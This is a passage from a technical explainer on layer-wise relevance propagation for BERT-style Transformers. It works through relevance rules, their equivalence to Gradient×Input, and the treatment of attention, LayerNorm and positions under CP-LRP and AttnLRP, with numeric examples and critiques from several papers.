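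Chefer and colleagues start with a relevance of one for the target class instead of its logit. All the rules below multiply the relevance from the layer above by ratios fixed by the forward pass, so this change only divides every score by the logit. The map looks the same if the logit is positive, but every sign flips if it is negative, and under the basic rule a word that raises the logit then gets a negative score.

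A third option is to explain the difference between two logits, which is 0.8 for the review. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* to explain why a model scores a singular verb higher than a plural one. As with a probability, a token that raises both logits equally gets no credit for it.

### Dividing the relevance of one neuron

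Suppose neuron $j$ receives inputs $x_i$ through weights $w_{ij}$ and has a bias $b_j$. Input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, and the neuron's value before its activation function is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to these contributions, and each input adds up what it receives from all the neurons above:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

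An output neuron with inputs (2, 1), weights (3, −2) and no bias receives contributions of 6 and −2, so its value and its relevance are both 4. The basic rule assigns the inputs relevance scores of 6/4 × 4 = 6 and −2/4 × 4 = −2. The second score is negative because the second input lowered the output.

Conservation alone does not determine this answer. Bach and colleagues show that the relevance could also be divided in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, which here gives (3, 1). The total is still 4, but every input now has the same sign as the output, which they consider unrealistic for many classification problems. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives a more extreme example, a map that conserves relevance by assigning all of it to the first pixel of every image, without explaining the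 classification.

The other common rules change how the neuron's relevance is divided, mainly to keep the numbers stable or to control negative evidence.

| Rule | Relevance of the two inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6, −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, with $\epsilon = 1$ | 4.8, −1.6 | 3.2 |
| Positive-only | 4, 0 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 8, −4 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, with $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ | 2, 2 | 4 |

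The epsilon rule deals with neurons whose value is close to zero. If the contributions are 6 and −5.9, they sum to 0.1, and the basic rule turns a relevance of 1 into 60 and −59. The epsilon rule pushes the denominator away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two scores shrink to 30 and −29.5. They now sum to 0.5, so the stabiliser has absorbed half of the relevance. The rule keeps the sign of negative evidence and shrinks the scores of all of a neuron's inputs by the same factor. A large $\epsilon$ shrinks scores most at neurons where positive and negative evidence nearly cancel. Papers use very different values of $\epsilon$. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001, while *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 to get smoother maps.

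The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions altogether. Writing $z^+$ for $\max(0, z)$,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\,R_j.$$

If the starting relevance is positive, the positive-only rule gives no input a negative score or a score above the starting amount. However, it discards evidence against the class and can credit an input that has no effect. Suppose a network computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and outputs $h_1 - h_2$, which equals $x_1$. For inputs (2, 1), the basic rule correctly returns (2, 0), because the two contributions from $x_2$ cancel. The positive-only rule ignores $h_2$, assigns all the relevance to $h_1$, and returns about (1.33, 0.67). The comparison of target classes later on covers how much class information such rules lose in practice.

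The alpha-beta rule treats the two kinds of evidence separately. With $z^-$ for $\min(0, z)$ and biases left out, Bach and colleagues' version is

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule. The sign of $\beta$ is easy to get wrong because both fractions are positive. A negative $\beta$ gives negative evidence a negative score, while $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ gives it a positive one, as the last row of the table shows. Many later papers put a minus sign before the second term and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$, so it is worth checking which version an implementation uses. The total relevance stays the same only if the neuron has both positive and negative contributions; with $\alpha = 2$ and no negative contributions, it doubles.

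The epsilon rule is the usual choice for text. Arras and colleagues note that it has worked well in language processing, whereas rules that favour positive evidence have worked better for convolutional image networks. The epsilon rule seems sensible for a sentiment classifier, where words like "dull" should be able to count against a class.

### Biases and activation functions

A bias contributes to a neuron's value, but no input lies behind it. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its value is 5. The inputs still get 6 and −2, which sum to 4, and the bias takes the remaining 1. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes the bias as an extra neuron that always has the value 1 and keeps whatever relevance it gets, since nothing lies below it. A bias of −1 has the opposite effect. The neuron's value is then 3, and the inputs receive 4 in total, more than the neuron had. In general,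 the inputs receive

$$R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

BERT has biases throughout, including in the pooler and the final layer, so its token scores don't normally add up to the logit even with a correct implementation. Bach and colleagues suggest that one can spread the bias's share over the inputs, but this credits tokens with something they did not cause. Arras and colleagues more usefully set all biases to zero to test the code, since the scores must then sum to the logit.

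LRP passes a neuron's relevance through its activation function unchanged, from output to input. Bach and colleagues justify this by arguing that, once a neuron's relevance is fixed, its division among the inputs depends only on their contributions to the sum. The function still matters indirectly, because it sets the neuron's output and hence how much relevance the neuron gets from the layer above. For example, a ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a neuron whose output is zero contributes nothing to the next layer and so gets no relevance.

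Passing relevance through an activation function unchanged works only if the function is zero at zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful maps with the sigmoid and softplus functions, which output 0.5 and about 0.69 at zero. With these functions, a neuron can have a sizeable output and relevance even when its summed input is close to zero. The epsilon rule divides by that sum, which produces enormous scores and concentrates the relevance on a few inputs. BERT's tanh and GELU are both zero at zero, so they avoid this particular failure.

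### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement, whereas Montavon and colleagues set out to derive such rules from the Taylor expansion.

The idea is to find a reference input $\tilde x$, a "root point", at which the function is zero, and to approximate the function by a straight line from there:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

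Each term of the sum is the relevance of one input. Expanding a whole network this way works badly because good root points are hard to find, and a root very close to the input may differ from it in ways that mean nothing to a person. A single linear approximation also cannot follow a function as complicated as a deep network. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each neuron separately, where a root is easy to find, and chains the results together.

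The example neuron, followed by a ReLU, shows how the choice of root leads to a rule. If the root is (0, 0), the terms are 3 × 2 = 6 and −2 × 1 = −2, the same as under the basic rule. For inputs that cannot be negative, Montavon and colleagues instead lower only the inputs with positive weights until the neuron reaches zero. Here the first input drops from 2 to 2/3, since 3 × 2/3 − 2 × 1 = 0. The terms become 3 × (2 − 2/3) = 4 and −2 × (1 − 1) = 0, the same as under the positive-only rule.

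The basic rule compares the input with an all-zero input, while the positive-only rule compares it with an input that has just enough supporting evidence removed. This derivation makes the positive-only rule look less arbitrary, but it requires the scores to be positive as well as conserved. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that no evidence contradicts the prediction, which is wrong for a review that praises the acting and complains about the plot. They also assume that biases are zero or negative.

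### From 768 numbers to one token score

When the backward pass reaches BERT's input, each token has 768 relevance values, one for each number in its vector. The score of token $j$ is their sum:

$$r_j = \sum_{d=1}^{768} R_{j,d}.$$

Summing preserves the total and gives each token a signed score. The input vector also contains the position and segment vectors, so the score of "dull" includes some relevance from its position and segment, not just from the word.

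Some implementations take absolute values, as Wu and Ong (2021) do with the "absolute sum" they use for LRP in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*. Taking the absolute value after summing removes only the sign, while taking absolute values before summing can also change the ranking.

In a simplified example with three numbers per vector instead of 768, "acting" has relevances (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), "dull" has (−2, 1.5, −0.2), and the comma has (2, −2.1, 0.1). Adding each token's values gives signed scores of 1.2, −0.7 and 0. Adding their absolute values instead gives 1.2, 3.7 and 4.2, which puts the comma first even though its large values cancel and it has no net effect on the logit. The absolute scores also don't add up to the logit, and a high score shows only that there was a lot of relevance at that position.

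### When LRP equals Gradient×Input

Gradient×Input multiplies each input value by the gradient of the logit with respect to that value. In a piecewise-linear network, such as one built from linear layers and ReLUs, the basic rule gives the same scores. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an early proof.

Let $g_j = \partial z_t / \partial z_j$ be the gradient of the target logit with respect to a neuron's value. At the output, the gradient is 1 and the relevance is $z_t$, so $R_j = z_j g_j$ holds there. Suppose it also holds for every neuron in some layer. The basic rule then gives each input of that layer

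$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_j g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,g_j = x_i\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i},$$

where the last step is the chain rule. So the relation carries over to the layer below. A ReLU doesn't disturb it. If the neuron is on, the function has slope 1 and leaves the value unchanged, and if it is off, both methods return zero. Repeating the step down to the input completes the proof.

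This equality still holds in a network with biases as long as $z_j$ includes them, but conservation does not. Without biases, each method's scores sum to the logit.

The example neuron has a gradient of (3, −2), and multiplying it by the inputs (2, 1) gives (6, −2), the same scores as LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that leave-one-out scores also agree if the network is purely linear. In the example, setting the first input to zero changes the output from 4 to −2, a drop of 6. Adding a ReLU ends the agreement because the output can then fall only to zero. The leave-one-out score becomes 4, while LRP and Gradient×Input still give 6.

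With other activation functions, LRP differs from the gradient. Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule is equivalent to Gradient×Input with each activation function's slope $f'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $f(z)/z$ in the chain rule. For tanh, this ratio is the average slope between zero and $z$. In BERT's pooler, which uses tanh, a neuron with $z = 3$ has an output of 0.995. Its slope is about 0.01, so the gradient almost vanishes, but the ratio is 0.33. LRP therefore still sends relevance through a neuron that is strongly active but no longer sensitive to small changes.

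The same result makes LRP easy to program. Arras and colleagues rewrite an activation function as $z \cdot [f(z)/z]$ and treat the bracket as a constant when computing gradients. The forward pass doesn't change, but multiplying the gradient by the input now gives LRP scores. The linear layers no longer require division by $z_j$, so they need no $\epsilon$. When they timed a later variant of LRP on BERT-base, this approach was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly at every layer.

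### GELU and residual additions

BERT's feed-forward layers use GELU, which is $z$ multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. GELU is close to ReLU for large positive and negative values but dips slightly below zero in between, reaching −0.16 at $z = -1$.

This matters most for the positive-only rule, whose derivation assumes that a layer's inputs are never negative. A negative activation times a negative weight makes a positive contribution, but a formula that keeps only positive activations and positive weights discards it. Chefer and colleagues therefore keep every activation-weight pair whose *product* is positive.

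GELU also breaks the equality with Gradient×Input, and can reverse a sign. At $z = -1$, the ratio $f(z)/z$ is 0.16, but the slope is −0.08 because the curve is still falling towards its minimum. Wu and Ong, who ignore the slopes of activation functions, note that GELU does not always increase, but they leave the consequences open. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so GELU does not make the basic treatment unstable.

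Residual additions do. For a sublayer with input $u$ and output $v$, the basic rule divides the relevance $R$ of each entry of $u + v$ as

$$R^u = \frac{u}{u+v}\,R, \qquad R^v = \frac{v}{u+v}\,R.$$

Chefer and colleagues consider $u = e^a$ and $v = 1 - e^a$ for a large number $a$. The sum is 1. If its relevance is also 1, the two parts receive $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$. For $a = 5$, that is about 148.4 and −147.4, and for $a = 10$, about 22,026 and −22,025. The total is still 1, so the individual relevances can become huge without violating conservation. The epsilon rule doesn't prevent this, because the denominator is 1, not close to zero. Gradient×Input gives the same huge values.

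Some of this may cancel further down, because $u$ and $v$ both depend on the tokens below. But $u$ belongs to one token's position and attention builds $v$ from all positions, so one token could end up with a large positive score and several others with large negative ones. This can happen at each of BERT-base's 24 residual additions. The example is artificial, but Chefer and colleagues report numerical instability at these connections in practice.

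Their remedy is to rescale the two parts after each addition. Let $S_u$ and $S_v$ be the total relevance of each part over all entries, and $S$ the total before the split. Then

$$\bar R^u = R^u\,\frac{|S_u|}{|S_u|+|S_v|}\,\frac{S}{S_u},$$

and likewise for $v$. Neither part can now receive more than $S$ in total. With $a = 5$, the relevances become about 0.502 and 0.498. The explosion is gone, but so is the minus sign: $v$ was pulling against $u$, and after rescaling it looks like support. Arras and colleagues object that this step enforces conservation artificially, and they leave the method out of their comparison partly for that reason.

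## Sending relevance through attention and LayerNorm

The basic LRP rules suit neurons that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. BERT's attention multiplies values by weights computed from the same text, and LayerNorm divides each vector by a number computed from that vector. If LRP treats these steps like ordinary layers, the relevance no longer adds up to the logit, and the gap is sometimes large.

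### What goes wrong in an attention head

Suppose one position attends to two tokens with weights .75 and .25, and the tokens' values are 4 and −4. BERT's values are vectors, but we use single numbers here for simplicity. The output is 3 − 1 = 2, and we let its relevance be 2 as well. The basic rule assigns relevances of 3 and −1 to the two values if we treat the attention weights as fixed, or to the two weights if we treat the values as fixed. Each pair of relevances adds up to 2, so assigning both gives a total of 4, twice the output's relevance.

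Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that this doubling happens for any product of two activation matrices, under both the epsilon rule (with a tiny $\epsilon$) and the positive-only rule. Each BERT layer contains two such products, $QK^{\top}$ and $AV$. The error compounds with depth, but only the relevance in the attention branch doubles, because the residual connection carries the rest around that branch.

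Gradient×Input also credits both factors, but its total is different because it continues through the softmax. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out that total in their Proposition 3.1. Let $x_j$ be the vectors that a head attends to, $x'_i$ the vectors that do the attending, $y_i$ the head's output and $s_{ij}$ the raw attention score before the softmax. In BERT, $x$ and $x'$ are the same vectors in two roles. Then

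$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(y_i) + 2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s_{i:},\,x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial y_i}.$$

The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ uses position $i$'s attention weights as probabilities and measures whether the tokens with high raw scores also have vectors that lie in a particular direction. They usually do, because the head computes the scores from those vectors. The factor 2 appears because each raw score depends on a query and a key, and each contributes the covariance once. Ali and colleagues state the result for scores and vectors with a mean of zero, but both extra terms in their general formula are covariances, so the result holds without that assumption.

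In the example, raw scores of 1.10 and 0 produce the weights .75 and .25. The covariance between scores and values is about 1.65, so Gradient×Input assigns a total relevance of 2 + 2 × 1.65 = 5.3 for an output of 2. In other heads the covariance term can be negative, and the head then receives too little relevance.

### What goes wrong at LayerNorm

LayerNorm has the opposite effect on Gradient×Input. Leaving aside the learned scale and shift, Ali and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.2 that

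$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only a millionth of the relevance gets through LayerNorm. BERT usually uses $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$, so even less gets through.

The Gradient×Input scores for a vector entering LayerNorm sum to zero. Their sum measures how the output would change if we scaled the whole vector slightly. LayerNorm cancels this scaling when it divides by the vector's standard deviation, so the output doesn't change.

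The vector (3, −1, −2) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so LayerNorm turns its first entry into 1.39. When Gradient×Input is used to explain that output, it gives the three inputs scores of about 0.03, 0.06 and −0.09, which sum to zero. A heatmap of these scores would still show a pattern, but their sizes have little to do with the 1.39 they should explain.

BERT applies LayerNorm *after* each residual addition, so even relevance on the residual path passes through it. BERT also normalises the summed token, position and segment vectors before layer 1. By the same proposition, if we compute Gradient×Input before that first LayerNorm and sum each token's 768 values, every token scores almost exactly zero. Implementations that use the whole summed vector therefore have to compute the scores after the first LayerNorm, or take absolute values or a norm.

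### Partial LRP: stopping at the heads

Stopping the propagation early can limit the damage. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) used LRP to rank the attention heads of a translation Transformer by importance. They started from the logit of the predicted word, propagated its relevance back as far as the heads, and summed the relevance that each head's neurons received. They then averaged these sums over many predictions to get a score for each head.

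A few heads in each layer received most of the relevance, and many of these had recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word, following a syntactic relation or picking out rare words. A separate pruning experiment supports the ranking. When Voita and colleagues trained the model to switch heads off, it switched off the specialised heads last. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15.

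Later papers turned this into a token-attribution method called partial LRP, which uses the [CLS] row of the relevance at BERT's last attention layer as token scores. It doesn't send relevance into the queries, keys and values of the layers below, and it assigns no separate relevance to position vectors. It takes a target class because it starts from a logit. But the vectors in the last layer already mix information from the whole review, so partial LRP scores positions in the sequence more than words.

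### CP-LRP: treating attention weights as constants

Reaching the input tokens requires a rule for each of the two troublesome steps. Ali and colleagues propose to freeze whatever makes the step nonlinear. Once the forward pass has fixed the attention weights, $O = AV$ is an ordinary linear layer with weights $A$, and the basic rule applies:

$$R(V_{jd}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}V_{jd}}{O_{id}}\,R(O_{id}).$$

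The index $d$ runs over the entries of the vectors. In the example with weights .75 and .25, the values receive relevance 3 and −1. The attention weights receive none, so the queries and keys receive none either. Earlier work treated the gates of LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, the same way.

For LayerNorm, Ali and colleagues freeze the standard deviation. What remains is the subtraction of the mean, which is linear:

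$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac1N)}{\sum_k x_k\,(\delta_{kj} - \frac1N)}\,R(y_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. They describe $N$ as the number of tokens, but BERT's LayerNorm averages over the entries of one token's vector, so here $N = 768$. The algebra is the same. For the vector (3, −1, −2), the rule gives 0.93, 0.15 and 0.31, which add up to the full 1.39.

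Nobody has to program these formulas. They are what Gradient×Input returns if the frozen quantities count as constants, and deep-learning software has a command for that. In PyTorch, `detach()` keeps a number in the forward pass but stops gradients from flowing through it:

```
# attention
A = softmax(Q @ K.T / sqrt(d_k))
O = A.detach() @ V

# LayerNorm
c = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
sd = sqrt((c ** 2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps)
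y = gamma * c / sd.detach() + beta

# explanation
logits[target].backward()
scores = (X0 * X0.grad).sum(-1)
```

The predictions don't change. The backward pass takes a little less compute because it skips the queries and keys. On SST-2 sentences, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for ordinary Gradient×Input.

They then checked conservation by comparing each output score with the sum of the input scores. One model was a sentiment Transformer for SST-2 that took its tokenizer and embeddings from a BERT model. The other was a two-layer Graphormer, a Transformer for graphs, that classified handwritten digits from MNIST cut into small patches. With CP-LRP, the two values were nearly equal for both models. With Gradient×Input they weren't, and on MNIST the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output. Rollout, attention flow and a gradient-weighted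 version of rollout also failed the check on SST-2, but this counts less against them because they weren't designed to conserve relevance.

Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining gaps for CP-LRP to biases. On BERT, relevance also leaks because their recipe leaves ordinary gradients in place everywhere except attention and LayerNorm. It therefore behaves like Gradient×Input at GELU and at the pooler's tanh, where strongly active neurons lose almost all their relevance. The $f(z)/z$ trick from the basic rules prevents this loss with one more `detach()`.

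In one application to a BERT-type model, Ali and colleagues explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs of a public DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, looking only at the relevance of people's names. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but some individual names carried sentiment. "Lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" pushed towards negative. Signed scores make this kind of audit possible, and the audit doesn't need invented template sentences, which the model might handle oddly.

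### AttnLRP: crediting both factors

Achtibat and colleagues keep CP-LRP's treatment of LayerNorm and give it a firmer justification. If we expand the normalisation step around the zero vector instead of the actual input, each output entry depends only on its own input entry, so all of its relevance passes to that entry. They treat attention differently from CP-LRP.

Their first rule concerns products. Suppose two numbers multiply to give an output. Setting either one to zero makes the output zero, so neither has a better claim to the credit. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result, therefore gives each factor half. Applied to every term of $O = AV$, this leads to

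$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_d \frac{A_{ij}V_{jd}}{2\,O_{id}}\,R(O_{id}), \qquad R(V_{jd}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}V_{jd}}{2\,O_{id}}\,R(O_{id}),$$

again leaving out the tiny stabiliser $\epsilon$. In the running example, the attention weights get 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the values. The total is 2, as it should be.

The second rule takes the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax to the raw scores. Achtibat and colleagues replace the softmax by a straight-line approximation at the current scores. Raising one raw score raises its own attention weight and lowers all the others in the row, which gives

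$$R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij}\sum_k R(A_{ik})\Big).$$

For the raw scores 1.10 and 0, this gives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) = 0.82 and 0. The half-and-half rule then assigns 0.41 each to the query and the key.

The attention weights had a total relevance of 1, but only 0.82 reached the raw scores. The remaining 0.18 stays in a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this because a softmax over $n$ tokens returns $1/n$ for each even when all the raw scores are zero, so no score is responsible for that part of the output. They count this relevance as conserved, as Bach and colleagues do with the relevance assigned to ordinary biases. But the token scores then don't add up to the logit, even in a network without other biases.

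The bias term can absorb much more relevance than that. If nearly all the attention goes to one token, small changes in the scores barely change the softmax output, and the bias term takes the attention weights' entire half of the relevance. The values keep their half, so heads that attend very sharply still pass on relevance, but less than heads that spread their attention.

Earlier versions of LRP tried to avoid any such loss. Some passed the softmax's relevance through to the raw scores, as they would for an activation function, and others spread the bias term evenly over them. Both can give relevance to a raw score of zero, which the next rule then divides by. On Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMa 2-7b, Achtibat and colleagues got relevances of up to $10^{15}$ with these rules, compared with at most 4 for AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Chefer and colleagues' version also belongs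 to this group, but it rescales the relevance of the two factors in each matrix product to limit its size.

AttnLRP can also run as a modified Gradient×Input. The softmax needs no change, because its rule is just what the ordinary gradient gives. Each product needs its gradients halved:

```
def half(t):
    return 0.5 * t + 0.5 * t.detach()

S = half(Q) @ half(K).T / sqrt(d_k)
A = softmax(S)
O = half(A) @ half(V)
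```

The function `half` returns its input unchanged but halves the gradient. LayerNorm keeps the frozen standard deviation from CP-LRP, and the activation functions need the $f(z)/z$ trick.

### Relevance for positions

None of these rules separately measures how much a token's position contributes to its relevance. A token's CP-LRP or AttnLRP score includes the position's share if relevance is computed at BERT's summed input vector, but omits it if relevance is computed at the word vector alone.

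Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, therefore treat the input as pairs of a token and a position, and give each its own relevance. For learned position vectors like BERT's, they apply the epsilon rule to the addition. With $E_i$ for the word vector, $P_i$ for the position vector and $R(x_i)$ for the relevance of their sum, each entry of the position vector gets

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\,R(x_i).$$

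Layer-wise relevance propagation splits the relevance of a sum in proportion to the values added. If an entry is 3 in the word vector and 1 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 8, the word gets 6 and the position gets 2. BERT also adds a segment vector, which must get a share too if the shares are to add up to the total relevance. The same rule works for the original Transformer's sine and cosine position vectors, because they are fixed numbers that the software can store in a table.

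Many newer language models, including LLaMa, instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues assign the rotation half of the relevance that arrives at the rotated query and half of what arrives at the rotated key, and track this relevance separately for each layer. This requires a method that propagates relevance to queries and keys, so they build on AttnLRP rather than CP-LRP, which propagates none to them. In BERT, positions enter only once, at the input, and the rule for additions works with either method.

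Bakish and colleagues prove that ignoring the positions' relevance breaks conservation. They also report better results than AttnLRP in both text and vision, and say that in some cases the relevance of positions alone beats standard methods. However, to get one score per token, they add up only the positive relevance values over all entries of the word and position vectors, which is hard to reconcile with conservation. In the earlier example, the comma's relevances cancel, but this method gives it a score of 2.1, more than "dull" with 1.5 or "acting" with 1.2. The method also discards the sign of a token's relevance. Anyone who wants signed scores can keep the rule for positions and use an ordinary sum.

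| Method | Queries and keys | Values | Position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | The covariance term, once each | All of the head's relevance | Inside the token's score |
| Partial LRP | Nothing below the last attention layer | Nothing below the last attention layer | Nothing |
| CP-LRP | Nothing | All of the head's relevance | Inside the token's score |
| AttnLRP | Half, before the softmax's bias takes its part | Half | Inside the token's score |
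| Positional LRP | As in AttnLRP | As in AttnLRP | A separate score |

DynamicLRP (December 2025) defines rules for single operations, such as an addition, a matrix product or a softmax, rather than for whole modules. Software can then follow the network's computation graph backwards and apply the matching rule at each operation, so new architectures don't need their own version of LRP. The rule for matrix products determines how much relevance queries, keys and values receive. Position vectors can also receive relevance, because adding them to the word vectors is an operation.

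### The case against constant attention weights

CP-LRP can credit a token only for what its value vectors add, but a token can also affect where the model attends. Suppose that the [CLS] position attends strongly to "superb" because an earlier layer wrote into the [CLS] vector that the text is about acting. Without the word "acting", [CLS] would attend less to "superb" and the positive logit would fall. CP-LRP counts the content that "acting" contributes but not its effect on the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this makes CP-LRP less faithful. It also prevents CP-LRP from explaining the neurons inside queries and keys, which matters more to people who study a network's internal parts than to someone who wants a heatmap.

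They tested the two methods, along with many others, on four models: ViT-B-16, an image classifier; LLaMa 2-7b, a language model; Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that routes each token to a few of its expert subnetworks; and Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model. The score in the first three rows of the table is the area between two perturbation curves, one made by removing the least relevant inputs first and the other by removing the most relevant first. The last two rows show how often the highest-scoring token lies inside the correct answer on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset.

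| Model and data | Rollout | Gradient×Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | 1.31 | 0.80 | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | −0.64 | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | −3.49 | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP has the best score in every row, but not always because of its attention rule. On the image model, Achtibat and colleagues used a different rule for AttnLRP's linear layers, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's value. When they gave CP-LRP the same rule, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, so the attention weights account for very little of the gap. They recommend skipping the softmax on such models when speed matters.

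Mixtral is also a special case, because its routing has a separate softmax and its feed-forward layers multiply activations together. CP-LRP has to handle these nonlinear steps, which BERT doesn't have. Flan-T5-XL is more like BERT because it uses only standard attention layers, and the two methods score nearly the same on it. The SQuAD scores also measure plausibility more than faithfulness, since they assume that the model relies only on the marked answer.

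The LLaMa 2-7b results are the best remaining evidence for sending relevance through the attention weights. The gaps there are large compared with the stated errors of about 0.05 on IMDB and 0.13 on Wikipedia. LLaMa is much larger than BERT and processes text in only one direction, so it is unclear how far the result applies to BERT.

### The case against AttnLRP

You et al. object that AttnLRP's scores depend on how a programmer writes out a product. They appeal to implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same attributions.

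Their example is the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output and its relevance are both 24. A program that computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ multiplies 6 by 4 last. The half-and-half rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the 6, then splits the 6's share equally between the 2 and the 3, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the program computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ instead, the rule assigns 12 to the 2 and splits the other 12 between the 3 and the 4. The scores are then (12, 6, 6), even though the function and its gradient are the same. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero, so the leave-one-out scores are (24, 24, 24) for both programs.

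A third answer, (8, 8, 8), is also possible. Achtibat and colleagues state their rule for products of any number of factors, so a program that multiplied all three numbers in one step would give each of them a third of the relevance. The symmetry argument behind the rule is sound for a single operation, but it doesn't determine how to group the operations. The same concern applies to any method that works operation by operation.

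To test whether this matters in practice, You and colleagues trained a small attention network on MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and fed in as sequences of 196 pixels. The network has no softmax, so $(QK^{\top})V$ and $Q(K^{\top}V)$ give the same result. This let them build two versions with identical weights that differ only in the order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of .79. Leave-one-out scores were identical for both versions, as were those from Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

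A correlation of .79 means that the bracketing changes the map noticeably but preserves much of its pattern. AttnLRP looks worse in the comparison with leave-one-out, where its two versions have correlations of .07 and −.07. But invariance alone doesn't make a method agree with leave-one-out, since Integrated Gradients passes the invariance test perfectly and reached only −.37.

In BERT, the softmax stands between the two products, so nobody can regroup them this way, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone who runs AttnLRP on a standard BERT gets the same grouping. The example therefore shows that the division between queries, keys and values rests partly on a convention, not that AttnLRP's scores for BERT are unstable. CP-LRP also depends on a choice about which factors count as inputs. If we apply its idea to the three numbers and treat the first two as constant weights, the scores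 are (0, 0, 24).

### Two errors at the softmax

You and colleagues' other objection applies directly to BERT. They see two ways in which sending relevance through a softmax can go wrong.

They call the first a structural bias. If all the raw scores are equal, the softmax spreads attention evenly by default, which is not evidence about any token. LRP would then spread relevance evenly too, while leave-one-out scores would be close to zero if the inputs themselves are close to zero. This describes the older rules better than AttnLRP, whose softmax rule multiplies by the raw score. A raw score of exactly zero therefore gets no relevance, and the bias term is there to absorb the default. Values still get relevance under AttnLRP, as they do under CP-LRP.

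The second error, from linearization, is more serious. When the raw scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly uniform, yet removing one input can change the output a great deal. A linear approximation at the current scores can't capture this change.

Suppose two tokens both have a raw score of 10, and their values are 4 and 0. The attention weights are .5 each, and the output is 2. AttnLRP gives the attention weights a relevance of 1 and 0, and the softmax rule turns this into 10 × (1 − .5) = 5 and 10 × (0 − .5) = −5 for the raw scores. Setting the first raw score to zero moves nearly all the attention to the second token and lowers the output by 2. Setting the second to zero instead raises the output by 2. The rule therefore gives the right signs, but its values are 2.5 times the size of the actual effects. With raw scores of 100, it would give 50 and −50, while the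 output would still fall or rise by 2.

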